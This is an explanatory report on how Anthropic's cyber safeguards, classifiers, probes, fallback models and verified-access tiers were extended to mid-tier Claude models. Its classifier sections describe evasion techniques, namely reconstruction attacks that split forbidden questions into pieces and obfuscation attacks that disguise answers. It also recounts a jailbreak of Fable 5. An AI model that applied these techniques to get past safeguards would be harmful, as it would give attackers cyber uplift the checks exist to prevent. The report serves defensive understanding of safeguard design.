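# Extending frontier cyber safeguards to mid-tier AI models

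## How cyber safeguards reached mid-tier models

Cyber safeguards are measures an AI developer takes to limit the use of its models for cyberattacks. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, automatically checking requests and answers, monitoring how customers use the model, and setting rules about who gets access. Developers built the strictest safeguards for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. On September 28, 2026, Anthropic extended safeguards of this kind to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-tier model. Mid-tier models are cheaper and faster than a developer's top models, but less capable.

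Most of the automated checks are classifiers, separate systems that judge whether a request or an answer falls into a restricted category. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block it, so the user gets no answer. The developer can instead re-run the request on a less capable model, called the fallback model, and give the user that model's answer.

Sorting requests is hard because much security work is dual use. An engineer who wants to repair a program and an intruder who wants to break into it both search for the same flaws. A classifier will sometimes flag a harmless request (a false positive) and sometimes miss a harmful one. Users also try jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. These range from jailbreaks that unlock only minor misbehaviour to ones that unlock a wide range of harmful output. A developer can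 guard against them by adding a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones pass. The margin mainly affects security professionals, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic runs a verified access programme for them, the Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards for applicants it has vetted.

### Model tiers and prices

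Anthropic sells four tiers of model. Haiku is the cheapest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and the Mythos class. The Mythos-class model on general sale is called Fable. For the fifth generation, longform.social reported that Mythos is the same model as Fable without certain safeguards, available to a select group of users.

Customers who build on the models pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, with separate rates for the text they send and the text they receive. The table lists these rates in US dollars per million tokens, taken from ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*, a third-party guide. The rates for Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 match Anthropic's own figures.

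| Tier | Current model | Input | Output | What Anthropic recommends it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Demanding reasoning and long-running autonomous work |
| Opus | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Most workloads, especially long coding and knowledge work |
| Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Well-scoped everyday tasks, bug fixes, documents |
| Haiku | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | High-volume work such as summarising |

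Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Even so, it is far cheaper than Haiku 4.5, which starts at $1 and $5 according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*.

A company sells several models because larger ones generally cost more to run and take longer to answer, and most jobs do not need them. Anthropic's *Models overview* advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 and move up to Fable 5.2 for demanding work, or where Opus falls short even at higher effort. Customers can also combine tiers, with an expensive model directing a task and Haiku doing the routine parts as a subagent.

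The tiers' capabilities overlap more than their prices suggest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step command-line work, Anthropic measured a score of 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 66.4% for Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike*, noted that at high effort Sonnet 5.5 can reach results comparable to those of Opus 5.5 at a similar cost per task. Price is therefore a rough guide to a model's capability, and it doesn't indicate how many people use the model. For example, Anthropic made Sonnet 5 the default for Free and Pro customers when it came out.

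### Why cyber skill rises with coding skill

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Repairing bugs and finding vulnerabilities both require a model to read unfamiliar code, work out which input makes the program misbehave, write a test that triggers the fault, run it, and try again when it fails. A programmer's assistant then writes the repair, while an attacker has the usually harder task of turning the fault into control over the machine. Training that improves a model at the shared steps helps with both jobs, whatever the developer intended.

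Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for Claude Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5. It said in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* that it had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks. In the system card, the report on capabilities, risks and safeguards published with the model, Anthropic inferred that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

Claude Opus 5 is a stronger case because its cyber skill rose much further. Citing the model's system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on cyber-related tasks. On the most dangerous tasks, Opus 5 was still closer to Mythos 5 than to its own predecessor, Opus 4.8. It could not string many exploits together as Mythos 5 could, and Mowshowitz suspects that model size explains part of the gap. He expects that keeping models smaller and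 withholding cyber training "won't work for long".

Sonnet followed the same course with Sonnet 5.5, three months after Sonnet 5. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 10.3% to 70.6%, and its cyber capabilities went from well below those of Opus 4.8 to roughly those of Opus 5. The two rises fit the account of shared skills but don't prove it, because successive models differ in many ways at once. Opus 5 also shows that the link is loose, since it rivalled Mythos 5 on many ordinary tasks but trailed it at writing exploits. A developer therefore cannot infer cyber skill from a general coding score.

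### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

The events that led to the Sonnet 5.5 decision began in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model at the top of its range, and kept it off general sale. Only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Anthropic said it was concerned that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user directed it to. A summary of the model's system card by hugobowne (*Section 1*) adds that Anthropic restricted access because of the model's cyber capabilities, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to do so.

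Restricting access kept the model from everyone else, including customers with no interest in security. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general sale, with cyber classifiers in front of it and the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Dianne Penn, who heads project management for Anthropic's research and labs, told reporters that the company had prioritized releasing Fable safely for non-cyber uses while it continued to work on general cyber use. Customers could buy Mythos-class ability for most work, but Anthropic reported in the system card that, because of these safeguards, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations.

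Claude Sonnet 5 followed on June 30, while Fable and Mythos remained restricted. *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (Axios, 2026) described it as a lower-priced model without the cyber-risk profile of the company's most powerful systems. Anthropic still turned on cyber safeguards by default, explaining that Sonnet 5 was somewhat stronger than Sonnet 4.6 at dangerous cyber tasks, though neither model could produce a working exploit in the company's test. Sonnet 5 received the same safeguards as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which detect and block dangerous use in real time. *Claude Sonnet 5 includes safeguards against dangerous cyber use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose protections less restrictive than Fable 5's because it judged Sonnet 5's overall cyber risk to be low.

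Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more capable at cyber tasks than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, the cheaper model, therefore got safeguards that Anthropic had designed for stronger models. These safeguards matched its abilities only roughly and erred on the side of caution.

Opus 5 came out on July 24. According to the security company NeuralTrust's summary of the system card, the model's cyber skill fell between that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse at exploiting them, according to the same summary. Anthropic set the model's safeguards at an intermediate level too. The classifiers let users search source code for vulnerabilities and triggered 85% less often than those on Fable, according to Mowshowitz.

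The same tier reached Mythos-class cyber skill on September 22 with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that it met or exceeded Mythos 5.1, the most capable cyber model Anthropic had released until then, on every cyber evaluation. Anthropic kept Opus 5's policy on what users may do, but temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on the classifiers' false positives. As a result, most cybersecurity tasks on Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

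### The Sonnet 5.5 decision

Six days later, Anthropic introduced a mid-tier model with cyber safeguards. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explains in one sentence that the model's cybersecurity capabilities are "comparable to Opus 5's", so it is the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards and fallbacks like those developed for Anthropic's most capable models.

Opus 5 was 66 days old when Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, which has comparable cyber skill at two-fifths of the token price ($2 and $10 per million tokens, compared with $5 and $25). Anthropic did not lower the safeguards along with the price. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits...* that the safeguards had "moved down a tier".

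Anthropic's developer documentation calls Sonnet 5 the first Sonnet-tier model with real-time cybersecurity safeguards, so Sonnet users had already encountered automated blocking three months before Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 changed how flagged requests are handled and which restrictions apply. On Sonnet 5, a flagged request could end in a refusal. On Sonnet 5.5, a higher-risk cyber request falls back to Sonnet 5, and the user can see the switch. Routine software development, including finding and fixing bugs, stays with Sonnet 5.5. The new restrictions are of a kind Anthropic had previously kept for its most capable models.

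Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet with classifiers that stop users from extracting the model's reasoning. Unlike the cyber safeguards in the same release, these classifiers protect Anthropic against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output.

The biology safeguards did not change from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Sonnet 5.5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold, at which a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Sonnet 5 already had the filters for that threshold, which are the same ones Anthropic used for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that they may flag some legitimate requests in microbiology and virology.

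Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards, which also limit research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic did not extend them to Sonnet 5.5. It estimated that the model's ability to help develop new weapons was similar to or below that of Opus 5 and well below that of Opus 5.5, partly because Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. A model can evidently match a more expensive one in one field and lag behind it in another, and Anthropic set the protections for each field separately.

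The two judgements also use different standards. For biology, Anthropic has a named threshold with a written description of what a model above it could help someone do. For cyber, it explained its decisions on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 by comparing each model with other Claude models. A reader can infer from "comparable to Opus 5" which safeguards to expect, but not what level of skill would have been too low to require them.

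### Haiku 5.5 and the October changes

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, on October 7. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* reported that its safeguards are stricter than those on Haiku 4.5 and looser than those on Sonnet 5.5. They are stricter than Haiku 4.5's because the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, though more advanced models remain well ahead of it. Users can do a wider range of defensive work with Haiku 5.5 than with Sonnet 5.5, but penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) is still blocked.

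Anthropic meanwhile reworked the exceptions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), it merged Project Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and divided the result into three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident investigation and malware analysis. It is open to security teams protecting their own systems, and to some individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities.
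- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks. Individual researchers cannot currently apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a limited group of organisations that may test high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

People outside the programme can still use the generally available models to review code, patch known issues and find vulnerabilities in source code they own.

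The top tier has since changed again. Anthropic's *Release notes* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than their 5.1 versions. Sonnet 5.5 remains the current Sonnet, at a quarter of the new Fable price.

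## How a request is classified and handed to a weaker model

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 why a file-upload page crashes, and the model finds and repairs the flaw in her code. This is ordinary software development, so the request stays with Sonnet 5.5. She then asks for a program that uses the flaw to take over the server, to convince her manager that the problem is serious. That request triggers the fallback to Sonnet 5, because writing exploit code is one of the higher-risk tasks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 blocca le richieste più pericolose*.

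### What the checks read

On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Content the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the same description for Fable 5 and 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 has similar safeguards, so the checks probably cover the programmer's source code and her first question too. A log file containing malware could trigger a check even if she only wanted a summary of it.

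Anthropic is also starting to consider what it calls "account trust signals", but it does not say what they are. Two customers could then get different results from the same request.

A classifier's decision looks different to the user from a refusal that the model learned in training. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Only a classifier's decision starts a fallback to a weaker model.

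### Text classifiers

Two papers by Anthropic researchers describe how such classifiers are designed. Both deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their measurements do not apply to cyberattacks, though the general designs probably do. Section 3 of hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card describes that model's cyber checks as probe classifiers similar to the ones in these papers.

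*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first design, in which one classifier examined the user's prompt and a second examined the model's answer. Both were language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow or block. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use.

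*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways around this arrangement. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example scattered through a codebase, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer. Some attackers had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer.

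The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It first assesses the prompt alone. As the model writes, it assesses the growing answer in small batches and can stop it partway through. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the earlier pair of classifiers, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

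### Two-stage checking and probes

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight classifier in front of the more compute-intensive one. The first classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a closer check by the second classifier.

In the first version of the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the second classifier on all traffic, the first stage used about 33% as much compute and the second stage about 10%. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, so making it more efficient offered the largest remaining saving.

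Probes do this by reusing work that the protected model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input instead of the text. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of learned weights (one for each activation), and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the weighted sum of the activations, plus b, into a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

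The researchers changed the probe's training in two ways. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not cause a whole answer to be flagged. They also gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly, so without this weighting, training would have pushed the probe to flag harmless openings.

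In the finished system, a probe monitored every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination worked better than either method alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, a weakness that matters for dual-use fields.

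Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used 3.5% of the computing power that the older pair of classifiers needed. These savings matter most for cheaper models, because a check with a fixed cost per token takes four times as large a share of Sonnet 5.5's output price ($10 per million tokens) as of Fable 5.2's ($40).

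### What carries over to another model

Anthropic had already applied this kind of protection to a mid-tier model, Sonnet 4.5, against a different danger. Much of that work can be reused, because the constitution and the artificial examples generated from it describe harmful content regardless of which model produces it. A text classifier can also work with a new model, because it needs only the text of the exchange. For example, Anthropic used a Haiku-based exchange classifier to guard Opus 4.

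The probe can't be reused unchanged, because its weights apply to particular activations in one model. Another model may have a different number of layers or represent the same idea in different places. Anthropic would have to run the training examples through the new model, record its activations and train a new probe on them. This is much less work than training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their examples to train the probe, and adding more did not improve it.

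A developer would also need to retest some settings. The threshold for passing a request to the second stage depends on the new probe's scores, and the threshold for flagging depends on what the new model's customers usually ask. The developer would need a suitable fallback model too.

Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Haiku 5.5 has the same chemical and biological filters as Opus 5 and the Sonnet models. If those filters include probes, the probes must differ between models, even where the rules and the text classifier are the same.

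### The four categories of cyber request

A classifier also needs a definition of what to block. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware, malware development, stealing data, hiding from antivirus software, and sabotaging power or water systems.
- High-risk dual use covers activities that are dangerous in the wrong hands but routine for security professionals. Examples are penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system, and moving from one compromised machine to others.
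- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign use has little potential for abuse. It includes debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, and working out how a piece of malware operates.

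Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests. Benign requests should pass, and Anthropic treats any that are blocked as probable false positives. Fraud without malware, cheating in games and solving captchas are outside the system's scope, although other classifiers may cover some of them.

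The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

Finding vulnerabilities appears in two of the categories. On Fable 5, Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to allow searches for flaws that they could. This line will move, because a kind of flaw stops counting as high-risk under Anthropic's definition once several widely available models can find it, even though it is as dangerous as before. A classifier also has to make this judgement before anyone knows what the search will find.

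For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says the deciding factor is who is doing the work and with whose permission. The programmer's request for an exploit falls into this category. Her request is legitimate if she is responsible for the server, but an intruder could write the same request and also claim to have permission. A better classifier cannot fully solve this problem, because the missing information is outside the conversation.

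### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic creates the safety margin by setting the threshold low, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A user who makes a request look slightly safer than it is may get past the threshold, but only for tasks inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Getting help with the core harmful tasks takes a stronger jailbreak. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's.

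An incident in June 2026 tested this reasoning. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their findings, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the technique had reached only the margin. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic said the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

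The size of the margin is separate from the policy on what users may do. Opus 5.5 has a wider margin, so a source-code scan that the policy permits can still trigger a fallback.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

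Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000. About 98% of the roughly 5,095 flags are wrong, because there are almost 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Now suppose a popular mid-tier model receives ten times as many harmless requests and the same 100 harmful ones.

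| | Original traffic | Ten times the harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 98.1% | 99.8% |

Each harmless user is as likely to be flagged by mistake as before, but this now happens to ten times as many people, while the classifier catches the same 95 harmful requests. To bring false alarms back to about 5,000, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.05%. If harmful requests also rose tenfold, 98% of flags would still be wrong, but the classifier would miss 50 harmful requests instead of 5.

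The same arithmetic applies to a wider safety margin. Suppose that, with the original traffic, a lower threshold raises detection from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. The classifier then catches 4 more harmful requests and flags about 15,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 4 requests could do and how much a false alarm inconveniences the user.

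Real attackers can try again, and their chance of success can change between attempts. Even with a 95% detection rate, someone who finds wording that gets through can reuse it, and may then succeed nearly every time, rather than 5% of the time, until the developer notices.

### What happens after a flag

Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, since a harmless user gets a weaker answer instead of none. It works the same way on the Opus and Fable models in Anthropic's apps. The app re-runs the request in the same conversation, notifies the user of the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

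Switching back does not always help. The original request is still part of the conversation, so the same check may flag it again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it originally planned to quietly weaken the model's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics objected strongly to the secrecy, and that Anthropic soon announced a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. With a notice, honest users know why the answer is worse, but attackers also learn at once which wording the classifier caught.

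The fallback model, Opus 4.8, has its own safeguards and may block a request that Opus 5 hands to it. The user then gets no answer and can only rephrase or apply for verified access. If Opus 4.8 does answer, an attacker gains little from the handover, since anyone can choose Opus 4.8 directly. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.8, with its safeguards, is acceptable for general use.

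Flagged requests on Sonnet 5.5 go to Sonnet 5, which is weaker at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, the fallback model for Opus 5. A flagged request is therefore likely to get less help on Sonnet 5.5 than on Opus 5, whether it comes from an attacker or from a security professional who was flagged by mistake.

Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings, but the classifiers still run. When a request is flagged, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model manually.

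Anthropic blocks some requests without a fallback. Attempts to extract a model's reasoning are the main example on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A block does not automatically affect the customer's account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation", although Anthropic can restrict or close accounts that it suspects of misuse.

### The different default on the API

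Developers who build products on Claude use its API, which lets one program send requests to another. Automatic switching to a weaker model is off by default in the API, so a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the API reports such a refusal as a successful response, with one field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping and another naming the category, such as cyber. Monitoring software that only counts errors will miss it, so an automated coding task could stop overnight without raising an alarm.

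A developer can have the API retry flagged requests on the model Anthropic recommends for each category, or name up to three fallback models from a list Anthropic permits for the original model. After a conversation falls back, the API sends its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which avoids repeating a check that would probably fail again. Neither option is available for Haiku 5.5, so developers have to build the retry into their own software.

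A refused request does not always reach the fallback model. If that model is too busy, the refusal stands. A fallback setting does not extend to subagents that the main model starts through its tools, so the developer must configure each one. Requests submitted in bulk cannot use the API's automatic fallback.

A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the API is streaming the answer, the user keeps the text that has already arrived and the weaker model continues from it, so the final answer may begin with a few paragraphs by the stronger model. If the API sends the whole answer at once, it leaves out the unfinished text and the weaker model starts over.

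These settings also matter to outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, offers a fallback setting in its testing software, with Fable 5 falling back to Opus 4.8 as an example in the documentation. A test measures the two models together when the setting is on, but every flagged task ends in a refusal when it is off.

### Safeguards on six models

The next table compares the cyber safeguards on six Claude models in general use. It draws on Anthropic's help pages, system cards and developer documentation, and on reports by Punto Informatico and Help Net Security. "Not stated" means that the information is in none of these sources.

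| Model | What Anthropic blocks | What it allows | Fallback model | Verified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Prohibited and high-risk dual use, plus much low-risk dual use | Routine security work, with frequent fallbacks | Opus 4.8 | No Fable model listed; approved users can use Mythos |
| Opus 5 | Exploit generation, penetration testing, scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities | Scanning source code, assessing known issues, secure coding | Opus 4.8 | Single level until October 6, 2026; since then not stated |
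| Opus 5.5 | Same policy as Opus 5, with a wider safety margin | Same policy as Opus 5, but most cybersecurity tasks fall back | Opus 4.8 | All three levels |
| Sonnet 5 | Prohibited and high-risk dual use | Routine security work; full list not stated | None listed; the request is blocked | Single level until October 6, 2026; since then not stated |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Higher-risk requests such as writing exploits; full list not stated | Finding and fixing bugs in the user's own code | Sonnet 5 | All three levels |
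| Haiku 5.5 | Penetration testing and other techniques that mostly help attackers; full list not stated | More kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5 | None automatic on the API; in the apps not stated | Accounts differ |

The sources conflict on whether the Cyber Verification Program covers Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security reports that security professionals can apply through the programme for reduced restrictions on the model, but Anthropic's programme page lists only Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

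Permission to scan source code is the only change Anthropic lists between Fable 5's safeguards and Opus 5's. Users may not scan binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually ship commercial software. The distinction gives the classifier a rough clue about the user, since people who maintain a program normally have its source code, but anyone can download the source of an open-source project. Mowshowitz remarked that the rule favours those who publish only binaries.

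Only the Haiku 5.5 entries in the table are less specific than those for Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 5 suggests similar rules apply, but a customer cannot tell from it whether Sonnet 5.5 is allowed to scan someone else's source code. Help Net Security's report that Haiku 5.5 permits more defensive work implies that Sonnet 5.5 blocks some defensive work that Haiku 5.5 permits.

### How verified access works

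The Cyber Verification Program supplies some of the context a classifier lacks, namely who the users are and what work they do. Before October 2026, the program had one level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that approval lifted blocks on high-risk dual use but not on prohibited use.

The current version has the three levels described earlier, and the requirements rise with each. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets them out in detail:

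- For Defense Access, individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A company's in-house team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims for two weeks, but high demand has lengthened the wait. Up to 75 people per organisation can use this level.
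- For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems, and list the tasks that it cannot do with Red Team Access. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic sets no target for a decision.

An organisation can apply for a higher access level and use a lower one while it waits. On most business products, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to particular workspaces or roles. This lets a company give its penetration testers looser settings than its other staff.

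Some activities remain off limits at every level, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, and anything the user says has a malicious purpose. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay the same. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked while it refines the classifiers.

By default, approval covers only the applicant's own systems and independent vulnerability research. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate permission, usually for a service where its own staff run the model and review the results. Anthropic does not yet accept products that would let a firm's customers prompt the model directly, because it would have vetted the firm but not the customers.

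Verifying an account does not establish that its user has permission to attack a particular target. An approved tester could still use the model to attack a system without authorisation, and the conversation might look the same as one about a permitted test. Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can check for misuse afterwards. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention.

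Defense Access looks like the natural choice for the programmer with the faulty upload page, because it covers validating vulnerabilities and individuals can apply. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Defense Access may be enough if she only needs evidence that the flaw is real, but a program that takes over the server would probably still be blocked.

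## The argument for setting protections by cyber capability

Anthropic tells users on its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that its "safeguards are built to match the capabilities of a model." Other large developers have adopted a similar principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers add safeguards when a model reaches a set capability threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

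The case for this policy has four steps:

1. The harm a model can do in an attacker's hands depends on its uplift, which is what it lets the attacker do beyond what the attacker's other tools already allow.
2. Uplift depends on the model's cyber capability, and not on its price or its rank in a developer's range.
3. Blocking requests has costs for defenders, who ask for many of the same things as attackers.
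4. Restrictions should therefore rise and fall with cyber capability.

### Harm depends on uplift

An attacker who can find a flaw with a free scanner gains nothing by asking a model to find it. If the model's developer blocks the request, the attacker runs the scanner instead, and only people with legitimate reasons for asking are worse off.

The dispute over the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 centered on which cyber capabilities it exposed. Anthropic maintained that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that in Anthropic's tests, even the cheap, older Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the findings and the exploit demonstrations. On that evidence, the researchers bypassed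 the safeguards but gained little by it. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the export controls lifted.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) assess the danger of a single answer by how much of an attack it completes, how much expertise that part would otherwise require, and how much damage the finished attack could do. One of their examples begins with a request to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. A scan for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, the model does the main technical work. If the user then tells the model to search the internet for targets and run the exploits against them, the model carries out almost the entire attack.

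The same answer gives more uplift to a novice than to an expert. Linder and colleagues suggest that developers could measure the gap between a user's ability and the level of the answer, but a single prompt often reveals too little about the user.

Attacks also have several stages, and a model that speeds up an easy stage changes little. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) therefore examine the whole chain of an attack in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. According to Linder and colleagues, this work focuses on bottlenecks, the stages that take significant money, expertise or effort, and on how far AI reduces those bottlenecks.

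### Capability, price and rank

A developer's training choices can make a cheaper model better at cybersecurity than a more expensive one. Anthropic assigned researchers to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. It reported that the model matched or surpassed Claude Opus 4.1 in many aspects of cybersecurity, while costing less and running faster. More recently, Haiku 5.5 outperformed Sonnet 5 on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security.

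Attackers can also switch models. If Anthropic had released Sonnet 5.5 without cyber safeguards, anyone the Opus 5 classifiers blocked could have moved to Sonnet 5.5 and gotten comparable help for less money. The safeguards on Opus 5 would then have protected very little, because attackers can choose the least guarded model that has the skills they need.

Price does matter in one way, because a lower price lets an attacker make more attempts. The same budget buys four times as much output from Sonnet 5.5 as from Fable 5.2. A hypothetical model that completes an attack in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Of two equally skilled models, the cheaper one is therefore somewhat more dangerous, which is a reason not to give it weaker safeguards.

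### What blocking costs defenders

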